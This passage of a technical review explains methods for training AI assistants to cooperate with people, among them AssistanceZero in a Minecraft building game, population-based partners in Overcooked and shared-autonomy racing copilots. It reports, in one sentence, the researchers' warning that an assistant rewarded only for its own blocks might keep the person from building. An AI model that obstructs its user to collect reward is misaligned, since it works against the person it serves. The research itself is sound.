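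They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. This failed almost completely. The human model they used for this comparison, a clone, finished 71% of the house on its own with 200 placements and removals. With a PPO assistant that had a memory, it finished 72% with 203, and the assistant contributed nothing to the house.

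The scoring helps explain why. If a block has probability *p* of needing to be removed, the expected reward for breaking it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. An untrained assistant cannot tell which blocks need to be removed, so most of what it tries loses points. The reward also includes the person's actions, which the assistant barely affects, and this adds noise that obscures the effect of its own actions. An assistant trained with PPO therefore stops building early on, before it has learned to predict the plan.

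The assistant's contribution rose to 7% when it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given an additional training signal for choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might gain by keeping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

### Predicting first, then planning

Their solution, an algorithm called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One neural network reads the history *h* of the game so far and has four outputs, known as heads:

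- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the plan.
- The human action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.
- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.

The goal head is a learned substitute for the belief b(θ). It outputs 11,000 numbers, ten for each position, instead of listing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These numbers are enough to score a move because the reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what the plan has at that position. The head also learns from a much less noisy signal than PPO does, because the training program has access to the true plan and can correct the head's predictions at every step, whether or not the assistant has built anything.

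The assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. AssistanceZero adapts the version in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do or which blocks are right, so the heads supply both. From the present history, the search picks the assistant action *m* with the highest value of

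Q(h, m) + c · σ(m | h) · √(Σₖ N(h, k)) / (1 + N(h, m)).

Here Q(h, m) is the average result of action *m* so far in the search, N(h, m) is the number of times the search has tried it, and σ(m | h) is the probability the policy head assigns to it. The sum runs over all the assistant's actions *k*. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy head but have been tried few times, and *c* sets the weight of this term.

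The search then samples the human's next action from the human action head, computes the new scene, and scores the step with the goal head. It repeats this until it reaches a history it hasn't visited before. There, the value head estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses this estimate to update the averages along its path. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The policy head is trained to match this choice, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

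Each simulated future includes the person's next moves, and the goal head updates its prediction after them. Unlike hindsight optimization, the search can therefore choose to wait briefly and observe the person when that is useful.

With the same human model, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The human model's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Turning off search during testing made no difference, so the advantage over PPO came from better training. Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's contribution to zero, as expected when the goal can be inferred only from the person's past actions.

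Training took about 8.2 million steps, equal to some 5,500 full-length episodes, all with a simulated person. The quality of the simulation therefore matters a great deal.

### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models to find a good one. They recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes, half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. They trained one clone on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18. Another three models each added search to one of these clones. The last two, AlphaZero and PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, learned to build well without using the recordings. PPO with this bonus approximates Boltzmann rationality.

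Cross entropy measures how well a model predicts what people do. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action a person took, so lower is better. The table gives each model's cross entropy for people building alone and how much of the house the model finished by itself.

| Builder | Cross entropy | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
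| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of all 18 episodes | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| The same clone plus search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

With the standard natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave a person's action a probability of about 1 in 7. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. Giving 20,000 actions equal probability would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than random guessing. It assigned high probability to efficient moves, but people often made other moves.

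That result counts more against one setting of Boltzmann rationality than against the whole family. A Boltzmann model with β at zero chooses at random, so it would have scored no worse than 9.9. A model with β fitted to the 18 episodes would have done better than the PPO model, perhaps by a lot. Still, the gap between 9.9 and 1.89 is wide, and no value of β would give a model people's preferred order for laying blocks.

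### Why a clone builds slowly

The best predictor of human actions built far too slowly, finishing only 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding error. A clone learns what to do in situations that people reached. If it makes an odd move, it enters a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse, so it drifts further from them.

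Small errors are enough to cause this. If a clone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying from familiar situations at each step and never returns, its chance of completing a 1,500-step episode without straying is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 22%. On average, it will spend nearly half the episode in unfamiliar situations. Testing the clone one prediction at a time, always starting from a situation a real person was in, will not reveal the problem.

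Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had described a similar problem in chess in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A clone of players rated between 1900 and 1999 fell hundreds of rating points short of the people it copied. Strong players look several moves ahead, which a clone that reacts to the current board cannot do.

Their remedy, piKL, gives the clone the ability to plan while holding it close to its original habits. Let τ(a) be the clone's probability of action *a*, and Q(a) the reward that the planner expects after it. The search approximately finds the policy π that maximises

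Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π neglects actions that the clone thinks likely. The number λ sets how strongly the clone's habits count. Adding a multiplier α for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and setting the derivative for each action to zero, gives

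π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)).

Suppose the clone places the next roof block with probability 0.3 and otherwise wanders off, and placing the block is worth 1 more than wandering off. The probability of placing it rises to only 0.32 with λ at 10, but to 0.55 with λ at 1 and 0.93 with λ at 0.1.

For games with simultaneous moves, such as Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction. The best policy is then proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each term is multiplied by τ(a), the clone's probability of choosing action a. If the clone chooses uniformly at random, the policy reduces to Boltzmann rationality.

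In chess, adding search improved both strength and prediction. The clone of the 1900-rated players predicted the human move 53.2% of the time without search and 54.3% with it. At some settings in chess and Go, the clone with search beat the clone without it in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better.

In the building game, prediction got slightly worse, from 1.89 to 1.98, but the simulated builder now worked at almost the same pace as people. Laidlaw and colleagues matched the pace by tuning the search setting that controls λ. When the builder was kept less close to the clone, it finished 39% of the house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. When it was kept closer, it predicted actions a little better but was too slow. The simulated builder also plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it never leaves a wall for the assistant to finish.

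### Which model trains the best assistant

A good predictor may not be a good training partner, so Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-evaluation: they trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model, for 100 episodes per pairing. Working alone, the eight simulated builders needed a median of 241 placements and removals. The table shows how much each kind of assistant reduced that number.

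| Human model used in training | Median actions by the simulated builder |
|---|---|
| None (building alone) | 241 |
| PPO | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 212 |
| Clones | 190 to 204 |
| Clones plus search | 176 to 182 |

The pair finished a median of 84% to 89% of the house throughout, so the lower action counts didn't come from leaving houses unfinished. The plain clone trained on people working with an assistant produced a better assistant than the one trained on people working alone (190 actions against 204), although each clone had only nine episodes of training data.

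Training with search also held up better when the partner changed. When the builder was the plain clone of all 18 episodes, the assistant trained with that same clone reduced the count to 166 actions and the assistant trained with the searching version reduced it to 159, a difference that may be due to chance. When the builder was the searching version, the assistant trained only with the slow plain clone did worse by a much wider margin, with 204 actions against 183.

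The PPO builder used 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant. Even the assistant that had trained with it made its performance slightly worse. The builder finishes 79% of a house in three minutes, which leaves an assistant little time to work out the plan, and any block the assistant gets wrong gives the builder more to do. No person builds that fast, but the result shows that an assistant suited to ordinary builders can hinder a much faster one.

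The comparison favours learned models over rational ones, but six of the eight test builders were based on recordings of the same five people. Three of those six also used search. An assistant trained with one of the six was therefore tested mostly with builders similar to its training partner, so the medians are weaker evidence of how well it would work with an unfamiliar person.

### Sixteen strangers

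Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested the assistant trained with search plus the clone of all 18 episodes by having it work with people. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation. To make the second assistant, they had a clone build 10,000 houses and trained a network, which couldn't see the plan, to predict the clone's actions. They then trained the network further on recordings of the experienced player acting as an assistant. The first stage resembles how companies train programs that autocomplete code.

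In simulation, the builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero, which is 27% fewer than alone. The imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. Predicting a person's next move helps little, because an assistant that acts only when it is sure of that move will mostly save them that one move.

Sixteen people each built a different house that no assistant had seen, once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied between participants, and they did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. The 90% confidence intervals ranged from ±0.3 to ±0.5, so the ranking is fairly secure even with sixteen people. Participants also needed significantly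 fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

Its response to corrections impressed them most. In one recording, the assistant had built the walls one block too high. The participant broke a single block from the top row, and the assistant broke the rest of the row. It did this because its goal head uses a person's actions as evidence about the whole plan, not because anyone had programmed the behavior.

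The study supports combining a learned human model, a goal predictor and search. It doesn't show how much the learned human model contributes, because no participant built with an AssistanceZero assistant that had trained with a rational builder instead. The evidence from real people on that question still comes from the Overcooked study, where the assistant knew the goal.

### Whether five people are enough

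Five people are a small sample of human variety. If one person in ten has some habit, a random group of five will include nobody with that habit 59% of the time. Four of the five had played Minecraft before, and all five had instructions to build quickly and efficiently in the solo episodes. The same experienced player helped in every assisted episode, so the clones learned how people respond to that one player.

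Researchers may also narrow the range of people in their data by filtering it. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings in which a pair of cooks earned less than roughly what one cook could earn alone, which removed the people who most need a helpful partner.

Training one model on everyone's recordings can also erase differences between people. Jacob and colleagues mention that clones of weak chess players seem to play better than the people they imitate, at least when the clones are set to favour their most likely moves. Each player makes different mistakes, so the mistakes average out. An assistant trained with such a clone would practise with a partner that makes fewer mistakes than anyone it will have to help.

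Laidlaw and colleagues argue in reply that their clones have memory, and that a model with memory can represent a mixture of people with different levels of skill. Suppose half the recordings come from fast builders, who pause on 10% of steps, and half from slow ones, who pause on 50%. A memoryless clone will always pause on 30% of steps, which matches neither group. A clone with memory can take its own past actions into account. Three pauses in a row are 125 times as likely from a slow builder as from a fast one, so after three pauses the clone will pause again with a probability of almost 50%. Over a full episode it will behave consistently as one kind of builder or the other, much like a person drawn at random from the group.

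The measurements fit a clone that uses its memory to tell builders apart, but they also fit one that learns habits all builders share. Removing the clone's memory raised its cross entropy from 1.89 to 2.13, so the past helps to predict what people do. Removing a simpler input, the clone's record of its own previous action, raised it further, to 2.40. People who have just laid a block in a row tend to lay the next one. Some of the benefit of memory, and possibly most of it, may come from such shared habits rather than from telling builders apart. Training on some people and testing on others would help to separate the two explanations.

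Even if the clone represents a mixture of people, that mixture includes only the people in its training data. The search then applies the same λ to every simulated builder, which nudges both slow and fast builders toward efficient play.

More recordings would ease the first problem, and collecting them need not be expensive. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero design that trains on episodes contributed by anyone who plays with it, but the announcement includes no performance measurements. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to act as a person with a task, and perhaps training it further on real conversations, which are plentiful.

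Varying λ would address the other problem. The chess results hint that λ should depend on skill, since the best predictions of players rated 1900 came from a weaker pull toward the clone than the best predictions of players rated 1100 or 1500. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies λ in the cooperative card game Hanabi. It keeps a single clone as the source of human habits but draws λ from a probability distribution, so that the simulated partners differ in skill.

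## Training against a distribution of human policies

The simulated Hanabi partners all share one clone's habits, but real people differ in habits as well as skill, and each person tends to keep the same habits over time. For example, a pilot who swung the arm left on her last three reaches will probably swing it left on the fourth.

This consistency is the best argument for training against a distribution of human policies. A copilot trained with many kinds of pilot can infer from the first few reaches which kind it is helping and adapt its help. A rule that treats every detour as noise cannot use this evidence, because its prediction stays the same however often the detour recurs. A clone with memory can use it, but only for habits that appear in its recorded data.

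The designer chooses a distribution P over human policies and trains the assistant policy σ to maximise

E[ J(π, σ) ], with π drawn from P,

which is the average reward over all the partners it might meet. During training, a program draws a new partner for each episode, and that partner usually keeps the same policy until the episode ends. Researchers disagree mainly about where P should come from. Some derive it from the reward for the task, and others build it from a collection of trained programs, with or without human recordings.

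### A prior over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, derive P from the reward and so need no recordings. They apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of to actions or sequences of actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following π.

This changes what the past can reveal. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality gives everyone with the same goal one memoryless policy, π_B, so earlier actions add nothing to the prediction:

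p(aₜ | past, sₜ) = π_B(aₜ | sₜ).

Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, the person's policy is unknown, and every action is evidence about it. The prediction averages over the policies that remain plausible:

p(aₜ | past, sₜ) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(π | past) dπ.

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, even though route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, while the policy distribution predicts route A.

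The same calculation works for the pilot who swings left. Let *x* be the probability that she swings left on a given reach. The swing is slower, so suppose that always doing it lowers βJ by 2 compared with never doing it. If every value of *x* is equally likely before we account for the reward, then p(x) ∝ e^(−2x). Each left swing we observe multiplies this density by *x*, and the probability that she swings left again is the average of *x* under the resulting distribution.

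| Left swings seen so far, with no others | Chance of another (concentration 1) | Chance of another (concentration 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Boltzmann rationality would give the same probability in every row. The designer must set the concentration, which describes how consistent people are assumed to be, before taking the reward into account. At 1, all values of *x* start out equally likely. At 0.2, most policies do nearly the same thing every time they reach a given state, so a single action reveals a lot about the policy. Laidlaw and Dragan used 0.2 for most of their experiments, and it predicted real people better than 1 did.

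### Representing people by a latent vector

A policy specifies action probabilities for every state, so nobody can list all the policies in a game like Overcooked. Laidlaw and Dragan represent them with a neural network that takes the state *s* and a latent vector *z*, a list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and outputs action probabilities f(s, z). Each value of *z* stands for a different person, and *z* stays fixed for an episode so that the person behaves consistently.

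In a small test world, a simulated person walks back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Laidlaw and Dragan used a vector of two numbers for this world. After training, one number controlled which side of the obstacle the person took on the way to the tree, and the other controlled the side on the way back, although the training did not explicitly require the network to separate these habits. For Overcooked they used 1,000 numbers, because assistants trained with only 100 performed worse.

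The network must produce policies in the proportions that the formula demands. If *q* is the distribution it produces, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *q* and the target amounts to maximising

E[β J(π)] + H(q), with π drawn from *q*,

where H(q) is the entropy of *q*. The first term favours policies that earn reward. The second keeps the network from producing the single best policy every time.

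Reinforcement learning can improve the first term, but calculating the entropy of a distribution over policies is intractable. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore use the fact that, apart from a constant, H(q) is minus the divergence of *q* from p₀, the distribution of policies before the reward counts. They estimate this divergence with a discriminator, a second network that gives each policy a score *d*. It trains to score policies from *q* high and policies from p₀ low, by minimising

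E_q[log(1 + e^(−d))] + E_p₀[log(1 + e^d)].

For any one policy, setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives q = p₀ e^d, so the best score is d = log(q/p₀). The average of that score over *q* is the divergence of *q* from p₀. The policy network can then maximise the average of βJ(π) − d(π), which rewards it for playing well and for producing policies that the discriminator cannot distinguish from random ones. The discriminator scores a policy from ten steps of play, because longer stretches made the policies too easy to distinguish and training became unstable.

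The assistant also needs a way to update its belief about a real person, and Laidlaw and Dragan tried two. One, mean-field variational inference, keeps a separate bell curve for each number in *z* and shifts the curves after every action toward values that make the person's actions more probable. The belief is explicit, but each curve has a single peak and is independent of the others, so the curves cannot represent the possibility that the person is either a careful novice or a distracted expert.

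The other method predicts actions without calculating a belief about *z*. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, recorded an episode from each, and trained a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, to predict the next action from everything before it. To predict well, the transformer must infer what kind of partner produced the episode. It predicted people's actions better than the method that uses an explicit belief.

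### Predicting cooks and helping them

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing Overcooked, using three of the kitchens. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on separate recordings from the same kitchens, although its only human data came from the current episode, which lasted about three minutes.

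More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing, and this inflates some of the scores. A version with no information about the reward seemed to predict about as well as the clone, but when Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, they found that it had mostly been predicting "stay". Boltzmann rationality looked better with those actions removed, though still worse than the clone and the policy distribution. Modelling whole policies therefore helps, but by less than the main comparison suggests.

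They then trained assistants with each human model and tested them with a simulated cook cloned from other recordings, not with real people. The assistant trained with the policy distribution did better than the one trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens, and came close to the one trained with a clone.

An assistant that remembered the person's past actions did about as well as one that saw only the present scene. This is surprising, because the main appeal of the policy distribution is that past actions reveal what kind of person is acting. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train. Memory may also have been of little use in this test because the simulated cook was trained to imitate pooled recordings of many people, so it probably had few personal habits to detect.

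The method also assumes that the designer knows the person's reward, which is reasonable in Overcooked but not in shared autonomy. For shared autonomy, the designer could compute a separate distribution for each goal, p(π | θ) ∝ exp(β J(π; θ)), and keep a joint belief over goals and policies. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve inferences about reward, but left this to later work.

The choice of β also limits which human policies the distribution covers. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, so β must be large enough to keep them from dominating the distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan set it about as low as they could without leaving the simulated cooks with almost no reward. The resulting distribution covers many ways of cooking fairly well but few ways of cooking badly, so it may not include how a real novice cooks.

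### Early checkpoints as unskilled partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces fictitious co-play, a simple way to include unskilled partners. The method starts by training 32 programs to play Overcooked with copies of themselves. The programs differ only in their random starting weights, but they still settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on.

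The researchers save each program at three checkpoints: before any training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners, from nearly random to expert, and the less skilled ones require no extra training. A new program then trains with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the new program has to adapt to them.

Removing the early checkpoints did great damage. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode.

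| Test partner | All checkpoints | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play programs of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained programs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An untrained program is a crude model of a novice, since people new to the game know what soup is and do not press buttons at random. Still, the assistant worked much better with a clone of real players when its training partners included untrained programs than when they were all experts. Strouse and colleagues point out that people often stand still in Overcooked, which fully trained programs rarely do.

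In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of partner. They delivered significantly more soup with the fictitious co-play partner than with a partner trained by self-play or one trained with a human clone (p < 0.001), and they preferred it. However, the clone was at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, less than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and trained it on half of that data.

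### Generating partners that nobody trained

A fixed collection of partners can cover only a limited number of combinations of habits. If people differed in ten independent habits, each with two options, there would be 1,024 kinds of person. A latent vector could represent all of them with ten numbers, and a generator that had learned the habits separately could produce partners with combinations absent from its training data.

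Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, applied this idea to recorded games. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a whole recorded game and outputs a distribution over latent vectors *z*. The decoder receives a sample of *z* and the player's past and predicts the next action. Training maximises

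E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, past) ] − w · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate prediction, so *z* has to carry information about how this player differs from others. The second term, weighted by *w*, keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution, because the designer will later draw *z* from that distribution and the decoder must turn any likely draw into a sensible partner. Unlike the Boltzmann policy distribution, the generator learns from examples of play, so its probabilities reflect what those examples contain instead of how much reward each policy earns.

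The examples can come from programs or people. Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from each of several populations of programs. To steer the generator with a small amount of human data, they encoded 20 to 50 human recordings, calculated the average latent vector z̄, and drew partners from a normal distribution centred on it. They also trained the decoder further on the recordings.

Liang and colleagues used three populations of programs: one from fictitious co-play, one from MEP, which gives the population a bonus for varied actions, and one from CoMeDi, which favours partners that score badly with one another. Eighty people tested the resulting assistants in two difficult kitchens, one of which allows both onion and tomato soup. The table gives average scores in one-minute games.

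| Source of training partners | Onion kitchen | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 34 |
| Generator trained on fictitious co-play | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| Generator trained on CoMeDi | 72 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| Generator trained on MEP | 81 | 88 |
| Human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Generator trained on human recordings | 60 | 78 |
| Generator trained on MEP and steered by human data | 91 | 93 |

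With programs as the source, the generator always raised the score, though the gain for MEP in the onion kitchen was not statistically significant. With human recordings as the source, it raised the score in one kitchen and made no significant difference in the other. The steered generator had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the margins calculated from their scores are 20% and 9%. Its lead over the human clone in the second kitchen was not significant.

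The steering itself clearly helped only in the onion kitchen, where it added 10 points to the generator trained on MEP, about three times the standard error of the difference. It added 5 points in the other kitchen, little more than one standard error.

These results also reverse the ranking from Strouse and colleagues. Training with the human clone produced a much better assistant than fictitious co-play did in both kitchens. But Liang and colleagues used eight independently trained programs instead of 32, trained the clone on more recordings, and tested in more complicated kitchens. Neither study shows that simulated populations are better than human data in general, or the reverse. The ranking seems to depend on how much of each the designer has.

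### Looking for the partners that cause trouble

The assistant will already handle most partners sampled from a generator well, so it learns little from much of its training. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GOAT, a method that trains a second program, the adversary, to choose latent vectors that expose the assistant's weaknesses.

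An adversary that simply minimised the shared score would choose useless partners. Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, and it settled on partners such as one that stood in a corner and did nothing. GOAT's adversary instead maximises regret,

V(π, π) − V(π, σ),

where V(π, π) is the score of the simulated partner π paired with a copy of itself, and V(π, σ) is its score with the assistant. A partner that does nothing scores zero with its copy, so it offers no regret. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the assistant has a regret of 60, which shows that good teamwork was possible and the assistant failed to provide it.

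The adversary can choose *z* but cannot alter the generator, which prevents partners from learning to recognise their own copies and sabotage everyone else, as they did in earlier methods. During training, the adversary concentrated on one region of latent vectors for a while and then moved to another, presumably because the assistant had learned to cope with the partners there.

Forty people played with GOAT and five other assistants in the same two kitchens that Liang and colleagues used. In the onion and tomato kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In the onion kitchen, its score did not differ significantly from that of MEP or the generator trained on MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three being close to the best possible score. They did not compare GOAT with the generator steered by human data.

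Regret measured this way probably makes training select novices less often. Two unskilled cooks deliver little soup together, so V(π, π) is low and the adversary gains little by choosing them, even if a better assistant could have done most of the cooking. Yet fictitious co-play worked because it included unskilled partners. The measure also has no direct equivalent in shared autonomy, because a pilot cannot act as her own copilot. A designer would need another benchmark, such as the score of a copilot trained for that pilot alone.

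### Whether the assistant adapts to its partner

An assistant can do well with a varied population without learning anything about its current partner if it finds one strategy that suits nearly everyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that training one assistant against a whole population tends to produce this kind of generalist. That may be another reason memory added so little in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiment.

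One remedy is to tell the assistant which kind of partner it has. The designer knows *z* during training, and the encoder can estimate it for a real person. When Liang and colleagues tried this, the assistant learned faster at first but got worse with longer training, because it came to rely on details of the encoder's output.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses coarser information. Its method, TALENTS, learns a latent space from the games of simulated players and groups the resulting vectors into a small number of partner types. The assistant learns a different adjustment to its own actions for each type. With a new partner, it compares the partner's actions with those predicted for each type and shifts its belief toward the types whose predictions were accurate.

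TALENTS updates its belief about the partner's type with a rule called fixed share, which allows for people who change strategy partway through. After each action, the rule spreads a small part of the belief evenly over all the types. Suppose there are two types, and each action is three times as likely under the partner's true type. After ten actions, Bayes' rule gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for the true type. If the partner then switches, it takes ten more actions to return to even odds. If the assistant instead spreads 5% of its belief evenly after each action, it favours the new type three actions after the switch. TALENTS outperformed earlier methods with new people in an online study, which used a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders.

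An assistant can also learn to represent its partner without being given types. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant in many kitchens with partners saved at different stages of training. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, so good predictions require some model of the partner. They found that the assistant's internal state carried information about how skilled its simulated partner was.

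In a study with 73 people, their assistant scored significantly higher than five others, including fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores when it was partnered with other programs. But predicting the next state also teaches the assistant how an unfamiliar kitchen works, so the drop doesn't prove that it was adapting to its partners.

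### Synthetic racing drivers

All these experiments with people involved two cooks with separate bodies and a shared, known goal. *Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) applied a partner population to shared autonomy. A simulated racing car adds the driver's steering and acceleration to the copilot's. In one experiment, the driver may want to overtake the car ahead or stay behind it. In another, the driver may want to keep to the left or right of that car. Help with the wrong aim is worse than no help, because the driver's and copilot's inputs conflict and can make the car spin.

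DeCastro and colleagues trained synthetic drivers for each aim and saved them at various stages, as in fictitious co-play. The copilot learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises in the futures it predicts. The model also predicts the driver's aim, with the correct answer supplied during training. At each step the copilot's reward is

r_task − ‖m‖ + r*(ŷ).

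The first term covers reaching the finish, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. The second penalises the size of the copilot's input *m*, so the copilot intervenes only when it can help. The third is the reward that an expert driver with the inferred aim ŷ would expect in the same situation.

The copilot was tested with imperfect drivers on a 960-metre section of sharp bends and a 370-metre straight. The table shows the average change in distance covered, in metres, compared with the same drivers unassisted. The plain copilot has a world model but does not infer the driver's aim.

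| Driver's aim | Bends, aim inferred | Bends, plain copilot | Straight, aim inferred | Straight, plain copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | +72 | −11 | +6 | −1 |
| Stay behind | +61 | −21 | +58 | −6 |
| Keep left | +55 | +22 | +5 | +11 |
| Keep right | +27 | +10 | −1 | −1 |

Inferring the aim helped on the bends, where the drivers had most room to improve. But the results varied widely, and for drivers who kept left on the bends, the standard deviation was larger than the gain. Distance is also an imperfect measure of help. On the straight, drivers who wanted to stay behind went 58 metres farther but earned no more of the reward that represented their aim. The copilot also made nearly perfect drivers slightly worse at overtaking on the bends.

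A copilot has to recognise the driver's aim and also predict how its own corrections will combine with the driver's next moves. DeCastro and colleagues built another copilot that looked at the last 1.5 seconds of driving and had no world model. It identified the aim about as accurately as the main system, scoring 98% during training, but it often steered drivers off the track.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the driver partway through with one who had the opposite aim, a change that was not part of the copilot's training. The copilot's accuracy in identifying the aim fell sharply and took four to eight seconds to climb back above 90%. A real driver who changed their mind about overtaking could not wait that long, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 110 to 220 metres in that time. The copilot still reduced the damage more than the plain one did.

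No real driver has used the copilot in a published test, and the synthetic drivers in these experiments came from the population it trained with. The results show that a copilot can learn to distinguish the aims in its training population and help with each, but they don't show whether real drivers fit into that population.

### Too little variety, or partners nobody resembles

A population of training partners may not include every strategy that people use. A generator trained on that population can blend and recombine its strategies but can't produce one that is missing, a problem Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". In the onion and tomato kitchen, CoMeDi produced no partners that used tomatoes, because mixing the two recipes can ruin a game beyond recovery and CoMeDi's training avoids such pairings. The generator trained on those partners never used tomatoes either,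 and the resulting assistant scored 35 with real people.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games might need unrealistically large populations, and that designers may bias the choice of partners. Steering with human data reduces this bias, but Liang and colleagues' method moves only the centre of the distribution. If half the recorded players make onion soup and half make tomato soup, the average latent vector lies between the two groups, and many partners sampled near it may behave like neither group.

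Adding more variety has a drawback, because the assistant also trains for behavior that no real person shows. In Overcooked, this mostly wastes training time. In shared autonomy, it can stop the pilot's actions from indicating her goal. Suppose there are two cups, and half the simulated pilots push toward the one they want 80% of the time, while the other half do so only 20% of the time. A push toward the left cup then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, whichever cup the pilot wants. However many pushes she makes, they give the copilot no information about her goal unless something else reveals which kind of pilot she is.

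The Boltzmann policy distribution largely avoids this by making policies that work against their own goal very unlikely. Fictitious co-play doesn't weight policies this way, but its worst partners act almost at random rather than consistently against their goal. Random actions weaken the evidence about the goal without reversing it.

DeCastro and colleagues collected some of the few data that can be used to compare a synthetic population directly with real people. Before building their synthetic drivers, they had 48 people race in a simulator on the same sections of track. People said they had tried to overtake in 89% of trials and did so in 70%, so drivers did need help overtaking, but few wanted to stay behind. Overtakes split almost evenly between left and right, and only six of the 48 people showed a statistically significant preference for one side, when chance alone would produce two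 or three.

This suggests that few people habitually overtake on one side, although the test was weak. Each person completed about nine overtakes on average, and someone with nine would have had to choose the same side at least eight times to reach significance. Drivers may instead choose a side each time based on where the other car is. A copilot would then have to recognise the choice afresh at every overtake, because what it had inferred about the driver from the last one would be of little use.

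## Correcting a person's inputs without a model of that person

A driver who decides which side to pass on each time she overtakes reveals her choice by turning the wheel. A copilot can follow her steering and keep the car on the track without estimating which side she prefers. Some researchers build shared autonomy on this idea, correcting the pilot's commands directly and leaving the goal to the pilot.

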